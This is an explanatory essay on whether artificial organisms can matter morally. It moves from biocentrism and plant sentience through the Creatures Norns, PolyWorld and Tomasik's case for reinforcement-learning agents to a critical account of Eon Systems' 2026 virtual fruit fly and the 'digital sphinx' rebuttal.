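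In *Respect for Nature* (1986), Taylor called every organism a "teleological centre of life", meaning that its activities are directed towards keeping it alive and reproducing its kind. An oak, for example, grows towards light, seals its wounds and makes acorns, so drought is bad for the oak itself. The oak therefore has a good of its own, but Taylor did not think that this alone obliges us to care about it. He argued that we have reason to treat all living things as having equal inherent worth if we also see humans as one species among many, all dependent on one another and none inherently superior.

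In *The Ethics of Life as It Could Be*, Witkowski and Schwitzgebel (2024) suggest that if natural life has intrinsic value, artificial life might have it too. A biocentrist, who thinks all living things have moral standing, would first have to decide whether software can be alive.

The philosopher John Basl thinks the argument proves too much. In *The Death of the Ethic of Life* (2019), he asks how an unconscious plant can have ends at all. The most promising answer is that its parts exist because of what they do. Leaves are for catching light because ancestors whose leaves caught light left more descendants. But the parts of a toaster also exist because of what they do, since designers kept the heating elements that browned bread and discarded those that didn't. If a history of selection gives an oak a good of its own, it should give a toaster one too. Basl finds it implausible that we owe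 anything to toasters for their own sake, and concludes that being alive is not enough to give something moral standing.

Defenders of Taylor can reply that an oak has ends of its own, while a toaster has only the purpose its makers gave it. Taylor drew this contrast, although in a 1981 article he left open whether some self-regulating machines might have a good of their own. But an organism can have a designer too. If biologists built an oak seedling from scratch, identical in every molecule to one grown from an acorn, it would be odd to say that drought was bad only for the seedling from the acorn.

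A better reply appeals to self-maintenance. An oak's leaves help sustain the tree that grows them, while a toaster does nothing to maintain itself. This reply excludes toasters but not designed organisms. The biocentrist must still explain why self-maintenance matters morally when nobody is there to enjoy the result, and Basl and other critics doubt that it does. The biocentrist could instead accept that toasters have a good of their own and say that it counts for almost nothing, but then it is hard to see why an oak's good should count for much more.

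These replies give different answers for software plants. If selection is enough to give something ends, an L-system fern may have them, but they are probably not a fern's ends, because the programmer chose its rules to produce a convincing picture. If the picture is meant to show a fern dying of thirst, the program is working correctly when the fronds turn brown, so a simulated drought that is bad for the depicted fern is good for the program that draws it. A plant whose rules had evolved inside a simulated world would be a stronger candidate for having a plant's ends, because its leaves would exist for the sake of its own survival and reproduction there.

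If self-maintenance is necessary, almost no current plant model qualifies. A tree in FINN must grow to stay on the list of living cohorts, but the computer maintains that list, not the tree. A single figure for the weight of all the leaves in a grid cell is not an organism on anybody's view, so Taylor's respect for individual organisms would not extend to it.

### Do plants feel, and would a model of one?

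A few researchers, including the philosopher Paco Calvo and the ecologist Monica Gagliano, think real plants may have feelings. In a 2014 experiment, Gagliano and colleagues repeatedly dropped potted *Mimosa* plants a short distance. The plants folded their leaves at first but soon stopped, and they still did not fold them when dropped again about a month later. Other teams have found that when a caterpillar bites one leaf, a wave of calcium carries a signal to distant leaves within minutes, and that anaesthetics stop a Venus flytrap from closing. Supporters of this view see learning, body-wide signalling and sensitivity to anaesthetics as signs of sentience, because animals we think are sentient show all three.

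Most plant biologists are unconvinced that plants are conscious. Lincoln Taiz and colleagues argued in 2019 that consciousness requires a brain of some complexity and that plants have nothing comparable. Single cells can also get used to a repeated stimulus, and anaesthetics affect cells that nobody thinks are conscious. Gagliano's most striking later claim was that pea plants can learn to associate a breeze with light, but Kasey Markel could not reproduce the result in 2020 using more plants. The sceptics seem to have the stronger case at present, because each of the proposed signs has an explanation that doesn't involve feeling, and plants lack the nervous system that makes the same signs more persuasive in an animal.

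If the sceptics are right, even a perfect cell-by-cell simulation of an oak would feel nothing. If Calvo and Gagliano are right, whether a simulated plant could feel depends on what produces the feeling. No program could have it if it comes from living tissue itself, but if it comes from the way signals pass between cells, a functionalist would expect a sufficiently detailed model to have it too. Even then, the plants in FINN and Madingley would not feel, because neither model includes signals within a plant. An L-system can include them, but the two rules that move a B along a row of As already send a signal from one end of a stem to the other, and nobody would say that the string BAAAA is in pain. Anyone who thinks that plants feel would have to say what else a plant's signals do before we could look for it in a model.

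## The Norns of Creatures: artificial animals with a brain and body chemistry

The Norns in *Creatures*, a 1996 computer game, have a neural network, a simulated body chemistry and genes for both, whereas the animals in TechnoSphere had a hunger level but no brain. Norns are small furry bipeds that hatch from eggs, learn simple phrases, breed and die of old age. The player raises them with an on-screen hand that can stroke or slap them. Steve Grand, a self-taught English programmer, designed the game. Times Higher Education reported in October 1998 that it had sold 600,000 copies.

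### A brain of a thousand neurons

*Creatures* (Grand, Cliff and Malhotra, 1996) describes a brain of about 1,000 neurons and 5,000 connections, divided into nine groups called lobes. Each neuron's state is a number. Incoming signals change this number, which then drifts back to a resting value. The neuron sends a signal only while the number is above a threshold.

A Norn's senses are much cruder than its brain. If a ball is in the Norn's line of sight, the program switches on a neuron that stands for "ball", without working out what the ball would look like on the Norn's retina. Two lobes then choose which object the Norn attends to, and the Norn directs its next action at that object.

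Most of the remaining neurons belong to three lobes:

- The perception lobe gathers about 128 inputs, including what the Norn can see and how hungry it is.
- The concept lobe has 640 neurons, and each responds to a combination of one to four inputs, such as "plant in view" together with "hungry".
- The decision lobe has only 16 neurons, one for each possible action, such as "walk west" or "activate it". The most active one determines what the Norn does.

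The body chemistry is a list of up to 256 numbered chemicals and their concentrations. Some of them represent drives, such as the drive to reduce hunger or to avoid pain, and a higher concentration means a more pressing drive. Two others, reward and punishment, change the connections in the brain. Events in the world release substances that raise or lower drives, and these take part in two kinds of reaction:

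DriveRaiser → Drive + Punishment

DriveReducer + Drive → Reward

The second reaction happens only if some of the drive is already present, so food rewards a hungry Norn but not a full one. Norns therefore learn to eat only when they are hungry.

About 320 genes specify all this. A Norn has one copy of each gene, whereas a human has two. When Norns breed, the program cuts the parents' strings of genes at gene boundaries and splices the pieces together, occasionally losing a gene, duplicating one or changing a value. Each gene also has a switch-on time, so some take effect only at puberty or in old age. Grand and colleagues wrote genes for structures such as lobes, receptors and reactions, not for traits like fearlessness. A Norn therefore inherits the reactions that make up its "pain", and players who learned to edit genes could breed a Norn that was always in pain, judging by its chemistry.

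### What happens when a player slaps a Norn

Suppose a hungry Norn is about to eat a poisonous plant. The concept neuron for "plant in view and hungry" is firing, and it feeds the decision neuron for "activate it", which in this case means eating. Some of the connections between them excite the decision neuron and others inhibit it. To use invented numbers, if the excitation is 60 and the inhibition is 10, the total for eating is 50. The total for "walk west" is only 40, so the Norn eats. Because the connections are carrying a signal to a neuron that is firing, they become temporarily sensitive to reward and punishment.

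Now the player slaps the Norn, and it cries out. The slap releases a drive raiser, which turns into more of the pain drive and some punishment chemical. The punishment chemical strengthens inhibitory connections that are still sensitive. If inhibition rises from 10 to 25, eating scores 35, so the Norn walks west.

Each connection has a short-term weight, which reacts strongly to a single slap, and a long-term weight, which changes slowly. The two drift towards each other, but the short-term weight moves faster. One slap therefore puts the Norn off the plant for a while, and repeated slaps have a more lasting effect. The sensitivity also fades, so if the player slaps the Norn after it has started to walk away, the slap mostly discourages walking.

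### The player who tortured Norns

In the late 1990s someone calling himself NornAbuse posted in the game's newsgroup that he loved to beat his Norns for no reason. Another player, an American sailor in his late twenties who called himself AntiNorn, set up a website called Tortured Norns to see how people would react to Norns that had actually been abused. It had pictures of them and copies to download. The journalist Mark Frauenfelder interviewed him for Wired.com in 1998 and later reprinted the article as The Magnet's *ARTIFICIAL LIFE*. It describes Norns beaten from the moment they hatched, starved, and handed over to the Grendels, a hostile species in the game.

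AntiNorn received death threats, one of which described in detail how the sender would chain him up, beat him and starve him. He said most of the senders were aged 12 to 16. According to Creatures Wiki, a fan encyclopedia, players founded a group called Equal Rights For Norns and tried to get his site taken down for breaking its host's rules. A player known as Eagle Woman collected about 60 signatures to have it removed from a ring of linked Norn sites. Her stated reason was the distress it would cause children, which doesn't depend on whether Norns can feel anything.

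Others downloaded the tortured Norns, nursed them back to health and offered the recovered animals on their own sites. If Norns could suffer, this would have helped the copies but not the originals.

Grand discussed the affair in Salon's *The emotional machine* (2002). He said he had never decided whether something was wrong with AntiNorn or whether AntiNorn had a point to make, and he was struck that some players seemed to value Norns above a man's life. Grand was willing to call Norns alive, in the limited sense that they persist by adapting, but he said they were "certainly not conscious" because they had no imagination. They react to what is in front of them and cannot think ahead or picture what it is like to be someone else.

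The Norns' lack of imagination is a good reason to think they don't dread the next slap, but a weaker reason to think the present one doesn't hurt. A dog doesn't need to imagine anything to feel pain when someone steps on its paw. Grand's conclusion may well be right, but it needs more support than this.

### PolyWorld: brains that nobody designed

Grand's team designed the first Norns' brains by hand, whereas brain wiring evolves in PolyWorld, a simulated world that Larry Yaeger built at Apple. Yaeger describes its creatures in *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld* (1994) as simple polygons on a flat plain where food grows. Their genes set the body's size, strength and maximum speed, as well as the brain's number of neurons, connection density and learning rate.

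PolyWorld's creatures have a more realistic sense of sight than Norns do. The program draws the scene from each creature's viewpoint and feeds the coloured pixels into its brain, so no neuron is assigned in advance to represent food. Other neurons control actions such as moving, turning, eating, fighting and mating. Everything a creature does, including thinking, uses energy, and the creature dies if it runs out. Its body then becomes food, so a creature can live by killing others. Two creatures produce offspring when they overlap and the mating neurons of both are active.

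The larger runs had more than 300 creatures with up to about 200 neurons each, and took about a week to simulate 500 generations. At first the program often had to maintain the population by breeding the creatures that scored best for eating, mating and moving. In successful runs the creatures eventually sustained their own numbers, and selection then depended only on survival and reproduction. The project's page, *An Artificial Life System and Computational Ecology*, lists flocking, foraging and avoiding attack among the behaviours that evolved. Levy (1992), in *Artificial Life*, describes creatures that gathered at the edge of the world, where they could reliably find mates and carcasses.

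PolyWorld's creatures learn by Hebb's rule, which strengthens connections between neurons that are active together and needs no reward or punishment. A creature may flee from an attacker because its ancestors survived by fleeing, without any chemical like the one that teaches a Norn. We can't conclude that a slapped Norn is in pain and a PolyWorld creature under attack is not just because programmers named one of the Norn's chemicals "pain".

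### From "pain" to pain

The label "pain" on one of a Norn's chemicals can't be evidence that the Norn feels pain. Grand and colleagues write that their chemicals "have no inherent properties", because each is a number whose effects depend entirely on the genes. If a programmer changed the label throughout the code, every Norn would behave exactly as before.

After the renaming, the Norn still has a quantity that rises when something hits the Norn, comes with a signal that discourages whatever the Norn was doing, and influences its later choices. Pain does all of this in animals, so a functionalist would ask how much of pain's role this quantity plays.

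A Norn's chemistry plays part of the role of pain. In a well-known definition, the physiologist Manfred Zimmermann describes pain as an aversive sensory experience caused by actual or potential injury, which triggers protective reactions and leads the animal to avoid the cause in future. A Norn learns to avoid the cause, but we can't tell from its chemistry whether it has the experience. Its brain also isn't a copy of a real animal's, as the brains of some simulated flies are, so we can't argue that it must feel whatever the original felt.

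*Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (Tomasik, 2014) gives an even simpler example, a program that smiles when its "mood" variable is "happy" and cries when it is "sad". The program only follows an if-then rule, although checking its own internal state and acting on it sounds like self-awareness. Tomasik would not call it conscious to any appreciable degree, but he thinks that programs which learn from reward and punishment deserve a very small amount of moral concern.

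### Tomasik's argument for a little concern

His argument has three premises. Sentience comes in degrees, depending on how many relevant operations a mind carries out and how complex they are. Reinforcement learning programs, which learn from rewards and punishments, carry out simplified versions of operations found in animal brains. Those operations matter to an agent's welfare. He concludes that these programs matter slightly.

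He gives several reasons to think sentience is graded. He rejects the idea that the mind is separate from matter, partly because it would then be hard to explain why a blow to the head knocks us out. If only physical processes exist, he argues, "conscious" is a category we put some of them in, much as we class some objects as tables, and such categories have borderline members as well as clear ones. Animal brains also vary gradually in complexity. If sentience had switched on all at once during evolution, completely unconscious parents would have had a fully conscious child whose brain was almost the same as theirs.

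Tomasik also points out that very simple machines can meet the rough requirements of scientific theories of consciousness. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many of its parts. He imagines a robot that measures light, temperature and its own energy, picks out the most unusual reading, and sends it to the parts of its program that handle memory and action. Tomasik thinks this robot is marginally sentient, though most people would disagree. He reasons that no single missing ingredient would make all the difference.

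The evolutionary argument shows that sentience probably had no sharp beginning, but it doesn't show that every simple system has a little of it. Nobody becomes an adult on a particular day, yet a newborn baby is not slightly adult. In notes of a conversation with Tomasik published by Open Philanthropy (2016), the researcher Luke Muehlhauser similarly argues that although the concept of furniture has fuzzy edges, an electron is so far beyond them that it isn't furniture even to a tiny degree. Tomasik replies that the fit between a thing and a concept shrinks with distance but never quite reaches zero. This usage is consistent, but it makes "slightly sentient" a much weaker claim than it sounds.

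The second premise has better scientific support. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the program calculates an error after each step:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward the program has just received, V(s) is the total future reward it expected from its previous situation, V(s′) is what it expects from the new one, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the program expected 5, received −2, and now expects 4. If γ is 0.9, the error is −2 + 3.6 − 5 = −3.4, so the program becomes less likely to repeat the action. Neuroscientists have found that brief bursts of dopamine in the midbrain closely track this kind of error. Norns learn less like real brains do, because they don't predict rewards, so a slap releases punishment whether or not the Norn had reason to expect it.

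The third premise is the hardest to defend, because learning about a reward is not the same as enjoying it. Tomasik himself notes that once an animal learns that a cue predicts food, its dopamine rises at the cue, even though the main pleasure comes from eating. So the best evidence that these programs resemble brains is about learning, while enjoyment and suffering may depend on something else.

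### When is a reward bad?

Tomasik, like Bostrom, suggests borrowing the rules for animal experiments if these programs matter. Reducing suffering could then mean training programs with rewards instead of punishments. He mentions *Creatures* and proposes that designers limit how much an artificial pet can suffer before it faints, dies or otherwise stops receiving the harmful input.

Replacing punishments with rewards may achieve less than it seems to. Suppose a program runs for a fixed number of steps and chooses a reward of −1 over one of −3. If the programmer adds 10 to every reward, the program makes the same choice, now 9 over 7. Every reward is positive but the behaviour hasn't changed, and Tomasik finds it absurd that a change of sign could turn misery into happiness. He thinks it more plausible that a bad experience is one the agent tries to escape, though he admits that seeking one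 thing often amounts to avoiding another.

Norns are less ambiguous in this respect because reward and punishment are separate chemicals that act on separate connections, so adding a constant could not turn one into the other. If a Norn feels anything when a player slaps it, the feeling is probably unpleasant. Some neuroscientists have proposed a similar division between reward and punishment in the brain, with dopamine and serotonin working against each other.

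### Labels, thermostats and very large numbers

Critics can still say that Tomasik's argument depends mostly on words like "reward" and "punishment". In *Do Video-Game Characters Matter Morally?*, Tomasik agrees that labels can mislead, and that a character who screams when shot may have nothing behind the scream. He wants us to look at what the code does. In *Which Computations Do I Care About?*, he considers someone who insists that a character enjoys being shot. He replies that this reading is far more strained than the obvious one, because the character runs away and its code has nothing about savouring bullets. The reply works well against someone who grants that the character has feelings and disputes only whether they are good or bad, but it doesn't help settle whether the character feels anything.

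Another objection is that the view includes too much, since a thermostat also detects a condition and acts to change it. The philosopher John Searle argued that if we drop the distinction between having goals and only behaving as if one had them, we will have to say that a falling stone wants to reach the centre of the earth. Tomasik accepts much of this. He thinks goal-directed behaviour differs from mechanical behaviour only in degree, and he cares about a thermostat extremely little, if at all. He writes that if human sentience is a boulder, that of a present-day game character might be a grain of sand. Accepting the conclusion makes his view consistent, but all the practical questions then depend on how much weight each system gets, which he has no way to measure.

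The philosopher Steve Torrance rejects the whole approach. He argues that whether he is conscious is a fact he knows, and that anyone who denies it has made a factual mistake, not a moral choice. Tomasik answers that people who agree with Torrance should still give some weight to the possibility that a learning program is conscious. A small probability of sentience would then play the same part in the argument as a small degree of sentience.

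Even if each simple creature has little moral weight, large numbers of them can add up. Sebo's *The Rebugnant Conclusion* examines the worry that utilitarians, who want to maximise total welfare, might have to put huge numbers of insects, microbes or AI systems ahead of humans and other large animals. Tomasik thinks the suffering of simple minds does add up. Some people would dismiss a Norn's pain because they think very mild pains, such as pinpricks, can never add up to torture. Tomasik replies that a simple creature's pain may be severe by its own standards and count for little only because the creature is so simple. He would therefore ask whether the pain is severe for that creature before multiplying it by the creature's small weight.

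Tomasik argues that there are too few game characters for them to dominate, since games mostly run while people are playing them, and at a human pace. He guesses that a fruit fly might matter thousands of times as much as a simple learning program for each step of learning, though he says he made the figure up. Salon reported that a million people had played *Creatures*. If each had run ten Norns at once, and each Norn counted for a thousandth of a fruit fly, the ten million Norns would have mattered about as much as ten thousand flies. Tomasik estimates that the world has about ten billion billion insects. He worries more about programs that run very fast and out of sight inside other software, because there could be far more of them.

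This reply depends on facts about computer games, so it would fail in a world with enough simulated animals. Vinding's *Reasons to doubt that suffering is ontologically prevalent* offers a more general reply. We only have to ask whether suffering in very simple systems is likely enough, and would matter enough, to deserve priority over other suffering. We don't have to rule it out. For Norns the answer is almost certainly no, though a designer could easily limit how long a player can hurt one.

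## The virtual fruit fly of March 2026: how it works and what it shows

Steve Grand's team invented the wiring of a Norn's brain. To copy a real animal's wiring, modellers need a connectome, a map of the connections between its neurons. The first animal with a nearly complete connectome was *C. elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long. Biologists published the map of its 302 neurons in 1986, and modellers have been trying to build a working virtual worm from it ever since. Their difficulties help to explain the virtual fruit fly that Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, showed publicly in March 2026.

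### Why a map of 302 neurons was not enough

The best-known attempt is an international project called OpenWorm. It aims to understand how the worm's behaviour emerges from the physical processes inside it (Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues, 2014, *OpenWorm*). By 2018, according to an overview also titled *OpenWorm*, the project had joined Sibernetic, which simulates the worm's soft body in a fluid or gel, with c302, which simulates networks of its neurons.

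A crawling circuit described in *c302* has 39 neurons, which drive 95 muscle cells. The connectome shows which neurons connect but not how strongly one affects another, so the modellers gave every connection the same strength, whether the two neurons shared one synapse or ten. They also overwrote some of the mapped connections by hand.

A 2024 model of a worm is more realistic. It combines neurons of the right shape, a body with muscle fibres in the right places, and a simulated habitat, according to the 2026 review *From small brains to smart machines*. The simulated worm zigzags towards food much as real worms do.

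Even a connectome with good figures for the strength of each synapse would leave out some of the ways neurons affect each other. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, point out that the worm's connectome alone is a poor guide to how activity spreads through its nervous system. Neurons also release chemicals that reach other neurons without crossing a synapse, and no wiring diagram shows where those chemicals go.

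### A fly brain made of identical neurons

Shiu and colleagues built their own model from the connectome of an adult fruit fly, which has about 50 million synapses. They used one of the simplest neuron models, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It works much like a Norn's neuron, except that its state is a voltage that returns to its resting level as soon as the neuron reaches the threshold and fires.

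Two equations describe neuron i between signals:

dvᵢ/dt = (gᵢ − (vᵢ − V_rest)) / T

dgᵢ/dt = −gᵢ / τ

The symbols have these meanings:

- t is time, and vᵢ is the neuron's voltage.
- V_rest is the resting voltage, −52 millivolts (mV).
- gᵢ is the neuron's recent input, also in millivolts.
- T is 20 milliseconds and sets how quickly the voltage responds to input.
- τ is 5 milliseconds and sets how quickly the input fades.

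When another neuron, j, fires, the program waits 1.8 milliseconds and then adds wⱼᵢ to gᵢ. The size of wⱼᵢ is 0.275 mV times the number of synapses from j to i. It is positive if j excites other neurons and negative if j inhibits them. The team inferred which of these each neuron does from software predictions of the chemical it releases. The threshold is −45 mV, and a neuron that has just fired can't respond again for 2.2 milliseconds.

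A resting neuron therefore has to rise by 7 mV to fire. If every synapse raised the voltage by 0.275 mV at once, 26 of them acting together would be enough. But a signal raises g, not v, and g has mostly faded by the time v responds. If n excitatory synapses act at the same instant on a resting neuron, the solution of the equations is

v − V_rest = (0.275n / 3) × (e^(−t/20) − e^(−t/5))

with t in milliseconds. The voltage peaks after about 9 milliseconds, when it has risen by only 0.0433 mV per synapse. Since 7 divided by 0.0433 is a little under 162, it takes 162 simultaneous inputs to make the neuron fire. They could come from 162 neurons with one synapse each or from a single neuron with 162. Fewer are enough if they act repeatedly, because each signal then adds to what is left of the previous ones.

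The team took every number in the model from earlier research except the 0.275 mV, which they chose so that the motor neuron for feeding would fire at about 80% of its maximum rate when the sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second. When they raised or lowered this value by 30% and adjusted the sensory input to compensate, the model's predictions were only slightly less accurate.

Other assumptions matter more. Shiu and colleagues treated the neurotransmitter glutamate as inhibitory, although it can also be excitatory in flies. When they switched it to excitatory, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model. They also assumed that no neuron fires until something stimulates it. In a real brain many neurons are always active, so one neuron can make another fire by silencing a third that was inhibiting it. The model can reproduce this only if some other input has already made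 the third neuron fire, and they suspect this is why it got one of the known feeding neurons wrong.

### What the 91% and 95% figures measure

Shiu and colleagues tested the model against living flies. They used flies genetically modified so that light could switch chosen neurons on or off, and watched whether the flies extended the proboscis, the tube they feed through. The motor neuron MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, so the team counted MN9 firing in the model as a prediction that the real fly would extend its proboscis.

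Some of the predictions were new. One group of taste neurons responds to low concentrations of salt, and earlier work had suggested that this response attracts flies. In the model, these neurons made MN9 fire less. When the team switched these neurons on in real flies, fewer flies extended the proboscis towards weak sugar water. Strong sugar water still triggered the extension, as the model had also predicted.

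Of the 164 predictions that the team could check, 91% agreed with the experiments. The predictions covered questions such as whether a given neuron responds to sugar, or whether a fly still reaches for water when that neuron is turned off. The 91% figure does not measure how well a simulated fly walks, finds food or behaves overall.

The 95% figure probably comes from an experiment in which the team switched on 106 types of neuron, one type at a time. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly lift its proboscis, and 10 of them did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, and 91 of them did not, so it was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. But only 14 types made the fly lift its proboscis, so answering "no" every time would have scored 87%. Because so few types had this effect, the 10 correct "yes" predictions out of 11 are more impressive. Without this experiment, the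 model's overall accuracy falls from 91% to 84%.

Both figures changed meaning as they spread. Michael Andregg, Eon's chief executive, credits the company's fly with "91% behavior accuracy" in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026), but the figure dates from 2024, when the brain model had no body. Eon's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross wrote in *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* that the 2024 model had predicted "motor behavior" with 95% accuracy. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* changed this to the motor behaviour "of the simulated fly". Gizmodo reported that the firing of the virtual neurons matched that of real ones with 95% accuracy. Shiu and colleagues made no such comparison, and they warn that their model's absolute firing rates are unlikely to be right.

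The number of neurons also varies between reports. Shiu and colleagues modelled 127,400, all the proofread neurons in the version of the map they used. Their summary rounds this to "more than 125,000". The complete map published in October 2024 has 139,255. Eon says the model has about 140,000 neurons, which is closer to the count in the complete map than to the one in the 2024 paper.

### Around the loop every 15 milliseconds

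Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains how the company gave this brain a body. Eon used NeuroMechFly, a virtual fly that other researchers had built from an X-ray scan of a real one. The body has 87 joints, and a physics engine called MuJoCo calculates the forces on them. In Eon's video, the fly walks towards slices of banana, stops to clean itself, walks on and eats.

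The program repeats four steps for every 15 milliseconds of simulated time:

1. It converts events in the world, such as a leg touching sugar, into activity in the matching sensory neurons.
2. It runs the brain model for 15 milliseconds.
3. It reads the activity of a few output neurons and translates it into simple commands, such as "turn left" or "groom".
4. It passes the commands to the body's controllers, which move the joints for 15 milliseconds and so change what the fly senses next.

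Most of the output neurons are descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain towards the body. DNa01 and DNa02 control steering, oDN1 controls forward speed, and MN9 controls feeding. A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, and they work in groups. Eon's engineers chose by hand how strongly each of the few neurons they used affects the body. They say a 15-millisecond step may be too long for some behaviours.

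Simulating the brain takes much longer than that. Shiu and colleagues needed about five minutes on one processor thread for each simulated second, so at their speed one pass through the loop would take at least four and a half seconds.

The cleaning scene shows how the parts work together. As the fly walks, imaginary dust builds up on it. The dust activates touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae. These excite a neuron called aBN1, which excites a descending neuron called aDN1. When aDN1 fires, the program starts a grooming controller, and the fly stops walking and brushes its antennae with its front legs.

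The route from the antennae to aDN1 comes from the connectome, and Shiu and colleagues had tested part of it. Neurons that respond to vibration have 103 synapses onto aBN1. If all these synapses acted once at the same moment, they would raise aBN1's voltage by about 4.5 mV, too little to make it fire. If each acted 100 times a second, their combined input would average 14 mV, twice what aBN1 needs. Another group of antennal neurons has 78 synapses onto aBN1. At the same rate, their input would average almost 11 mV, which should also be enough. In the full model, however, this second group barely activates aBN1, and recordings from real flies confirmed this. This is probably because the group also excites three neurons that inhibit aBN1. When the team silenced those three in the model, the second group made aBN1 fire.

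The leg movements have no comparable support. Eon took the walking controllers from NeuroMechFly with slight changes, and they had learned to walk by imitating real flies, without using a connectome. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the ventral nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, turn a command to walk into leg movements. Eon's model does not include these neurons. Eon compares its method to predicting what a car will do from the steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. That is reasonable for predicting where the car will go, but it means that a realistic stride is no evidence that the brain model is right.

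The video also makes the brain model look more active than it is. A separate model of the fly's visual system produces the flickering neural activity shown beside the walking fly, according to the Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*. Eon feeds this activity into the brain model, but describes it as "somewhat 'decorative'" because it has little effect on what the fly does.

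Even the decision to walk may come from outside the brain model. As of March 2026, Eon had published the code for the brain but not for its connection to the body, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. In *You wouldn't SIMULATE a fruit fly?*, a hobbyist rebuilt the system from the public code and got the fly to shuffle forwards. The fly moved because of direct stimulation of P9, a neuron that triggers forward walking, although the taste of sugar had at first seemed to be the cause. *You wouldn't SIMULATE a fruit fly?* concludes that Eon probably stimulates P9 directly too. This is an inference from incomplete code, but it fits the design of the brain model, in which every neuron is silent until something stimulates it, so the fly can't start walking on its own.

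### What Eon's fly lacks

Eon lists many of the omissions itself. The model has no learning, no hormonal changes and almost no internal state. In a living fly, hunger, arousal, mating and recent experience all change how the brain responds to the same stimulus. Living flies extend the proboscis to sugar when they are hungry, but the brain model doesn't track how much Eon's fly has eaten, so sugar should have much the same effect however much it has already had.

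Andregg adds that the fly can't form long-term memories, because the strengths of its connections never change. He also says that Eon could not trace the motor neurons to the muscles, since nobody had scanned the body that belonged to the brain. Eon hopes to scan both brain and body in future. The model also ignores the shapes of neurons, treats them all as identical apart from their connections, and leaves out neuromodulators.

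One failure in the 2024 tests shows that such chemicals matter even for a simple reflex. A cell type called Usnea clearly contributes to feeding in real flies, but in the model feeding neither required Usnea nor could be triggered by it alone. Shiu and colleagues suspected that Usnea works by releasing small signalling proteins. When they blocked a gene that Usnea cells need to make such proteins, flies fed less, as they did when the team silenced the cells altogether.

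The virtual fly also lacks an escape response. In the brain model, neurons that detect an approaching object activate neurons involved in escape, but Eon had not yet connected these to the body, so the fly would keep walking if a shadow fell on it.

Whether this counts as an upload depends partly on how the word is defined. Andregg told The Verge that uploading comes in levels. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a critical essay from the same month, replies that by that standard, the 2024 brain model was already a partial upload before Eon gave it a body, as is any model that uses a connectome. It argues that an uploaded fly should be able to do whatever the original could. "Brain emulation" also fits poorly if it means preserving the function of a whole nervous system, since the evidence covers only a few circuits for taste and grooming. Eon writes that its results do not prove that structure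 alone can reproduce everything a fly does.

### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, a University of Washington team posted a deliberately absurd model in reply. *The digital sphinx* (Brunton et al., 2026) describes a virtual fly with the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*. The worm has no legs, and a fly's six legs have more motor neurons than the worm has neurons in total.

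The fly's body had 148 sensors that measured the angles of its legs and body and how fast these changed. The team fed the readings into the worm's 82 sensory neurons at random, so a neuron for smell could receive the angle of a knee. They based the strength of each connection between the worm's neurons on its number of synapses and did not adjust it afterwards. An artificial neural network then converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the 42 actuators that moved the fly's legs.

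The team trained only this last network, using deep reinforcement learning with rewards for matching the leg movements of real flies. After training, the virtual fly walked very realistically, with the right joint angles and leg coordination.

Brunton and colleagues conclude that deep reinforcement learning is so good at fitting data that it can produce lifelike behaviour from an incomplete or wrong brain model. They also conclude that even an accurate brain in an accurate body becomes meaningless if the connections between them have no basis in biology. They think a network with random connections would have done as well as the worm's, because all the learning happened in the part that controlled the legs.

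They did not test that last claim, which was the main complaint of one of the three scientists who reviewed the paper for the journal eLife. This reviewer wanted the experiment repeated with a random network, a shuffled connectome or some other simple system in place of the worm. The reviewer also noted that the team was trying to refute a model whose details Eon had not fully disclosed, and that imitating a short stretch of walking might be an easy task.

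The other two reviewers doubted that the worm's brain was as irrelevant as it looked. A worm crawls by bending from side to side, so its nervous system must produce rhythms, and walking is also rhythmic. The trained network might have picked up a real rhythm in the worm's circuits and passed it to the legs. If so, the sphinx would be a bad model of a fly but not a meaningless one, and it might fail at tasks that need more than a rhythm, such as finding its way by sight. One of these reviewers also asked how anyone would have spotted the problem if the team had used a fly's brain and a plausible set of senses.

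### How far the criticism applies to Eon's fly

Eon built its fly differently from the sphinx, though many people took the sphinx as a refutation of Eon. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that Eon also used deep reinforcement learning to join its pieces, but Eon's own description mentions no such step between the brain and the body. Its engineers set the links by hand, using neurons that have similar jobs in living flies, and the walking controllers had already learned their task separately. So no training process could have learned to turn meaningless brain activity into sensible behaviour, as may have happened in the sphinx.

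The neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga told The Transmitter that any random network connected to NeuroMechFly in this way might produce a walking fly. He may be right about walking, since the controller can make the body walk whenever it receives a command to go forward. But Eon's fly can't eat unless MN9 fires, and that depends on the strengths of the connections in the brain. Shiu and colleagues shuffled those strengths in their brain model 100 times and activated the sugar-sensing neurons each time. MN9 fired in only one of the shuffled brains, whereas it fired in every run with the real connectome.

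*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that a script with three rules (groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk forward) would produce much the same video as Eon's. Carboncopies adds that the fly's surroundings are so simple that there may be only one sensible thing to do at any moment. The brain model probably does determine when the fly grooms and feeds, but the video can't show this, because a script would produce the same behavior. Almost all the evidence that the connectome contributes something useful comes from the experiments of 2024. Eon added a useful piece of engineering by showing that existing models of a brain and a body can run together in a loop.

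Shiu, who now works at Eon, partly agrees. He told The Transmitter that the fly is not a full copy and that he might prefer to call it a "digital twin" or an "embodied model".

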